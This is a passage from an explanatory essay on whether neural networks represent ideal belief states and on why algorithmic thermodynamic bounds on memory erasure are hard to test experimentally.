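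In a further experiment, two random digits came first, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The researchers couldn't recover the states from the final layer alone but could from all the layers combined. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only weakly followed distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't need, which the final layer can drop because it leads only to that prediction.

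The regression shows that information about the ideal belief is present in the network in a simple form, but the network might not use it. It might instead calculate its predictions from other numbers that happen to vary with the ideal belief. To test Thobani's requirement that an agent use its model to guide its behaviour, researchers could change the activations so that they represent a different belief, and check whether the network's predictions change as that belief implies.

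The method also requires researchers to know the correct beliefs in advance. They can calculate these for a process they designed, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. The limits on small memories also don't directly apply to these networks. A transformer can look back at everything in its input, so the numbers at one position don't have to summarize the whole past the way the eight states of a coin-watching machine do.

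### Why the algorithmic claims are hard to test

The engines and bacteria all stayed within the theoretical limits, but those limits apply to averages over many runs. Ebtekar and Hutter's theorems concern the complexity of a single state, which none of these experiments measured. Most of the memories were also too small to test these theorems, because the unknown constant in them could be far larger than one bit.

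A long series of one-bit resets can release much more heat than the algorithmic minimum. Suppose Bérut and colleagues had run a thousand resets from the left well followed by a thousand from the right. A very short program could print the list of starting positions, so the algorithmic minimum for erasing the list would be close to zero. Their procedure would still have released about 0.7 kT per bit. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because their procedure treated each bit separately.

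A machine built to use the pattern could release far less heat. But Shannon entropy leads to the same prediction for anyone who assigns that pattern a high probability, so measuring less heat wouldn't favour either theory.

Finding a machine that beats the algorithmic minimum would be more informative, but nobody can compute that minimum for a particular string. If a simple machine cleared a string while releasing surprisingly little heat, Ebtekar and Hutter's theorem would imply that the string had a shorter description than anyone had noticed. Coin tosses avoid this difficulty because they are almost always incompressible. A machine that regularly cleared a million fresh tosses with half the usual heat would refute both the theorem and the ordinary form of Landauer's principle, so this test couldn't distinguish between them.
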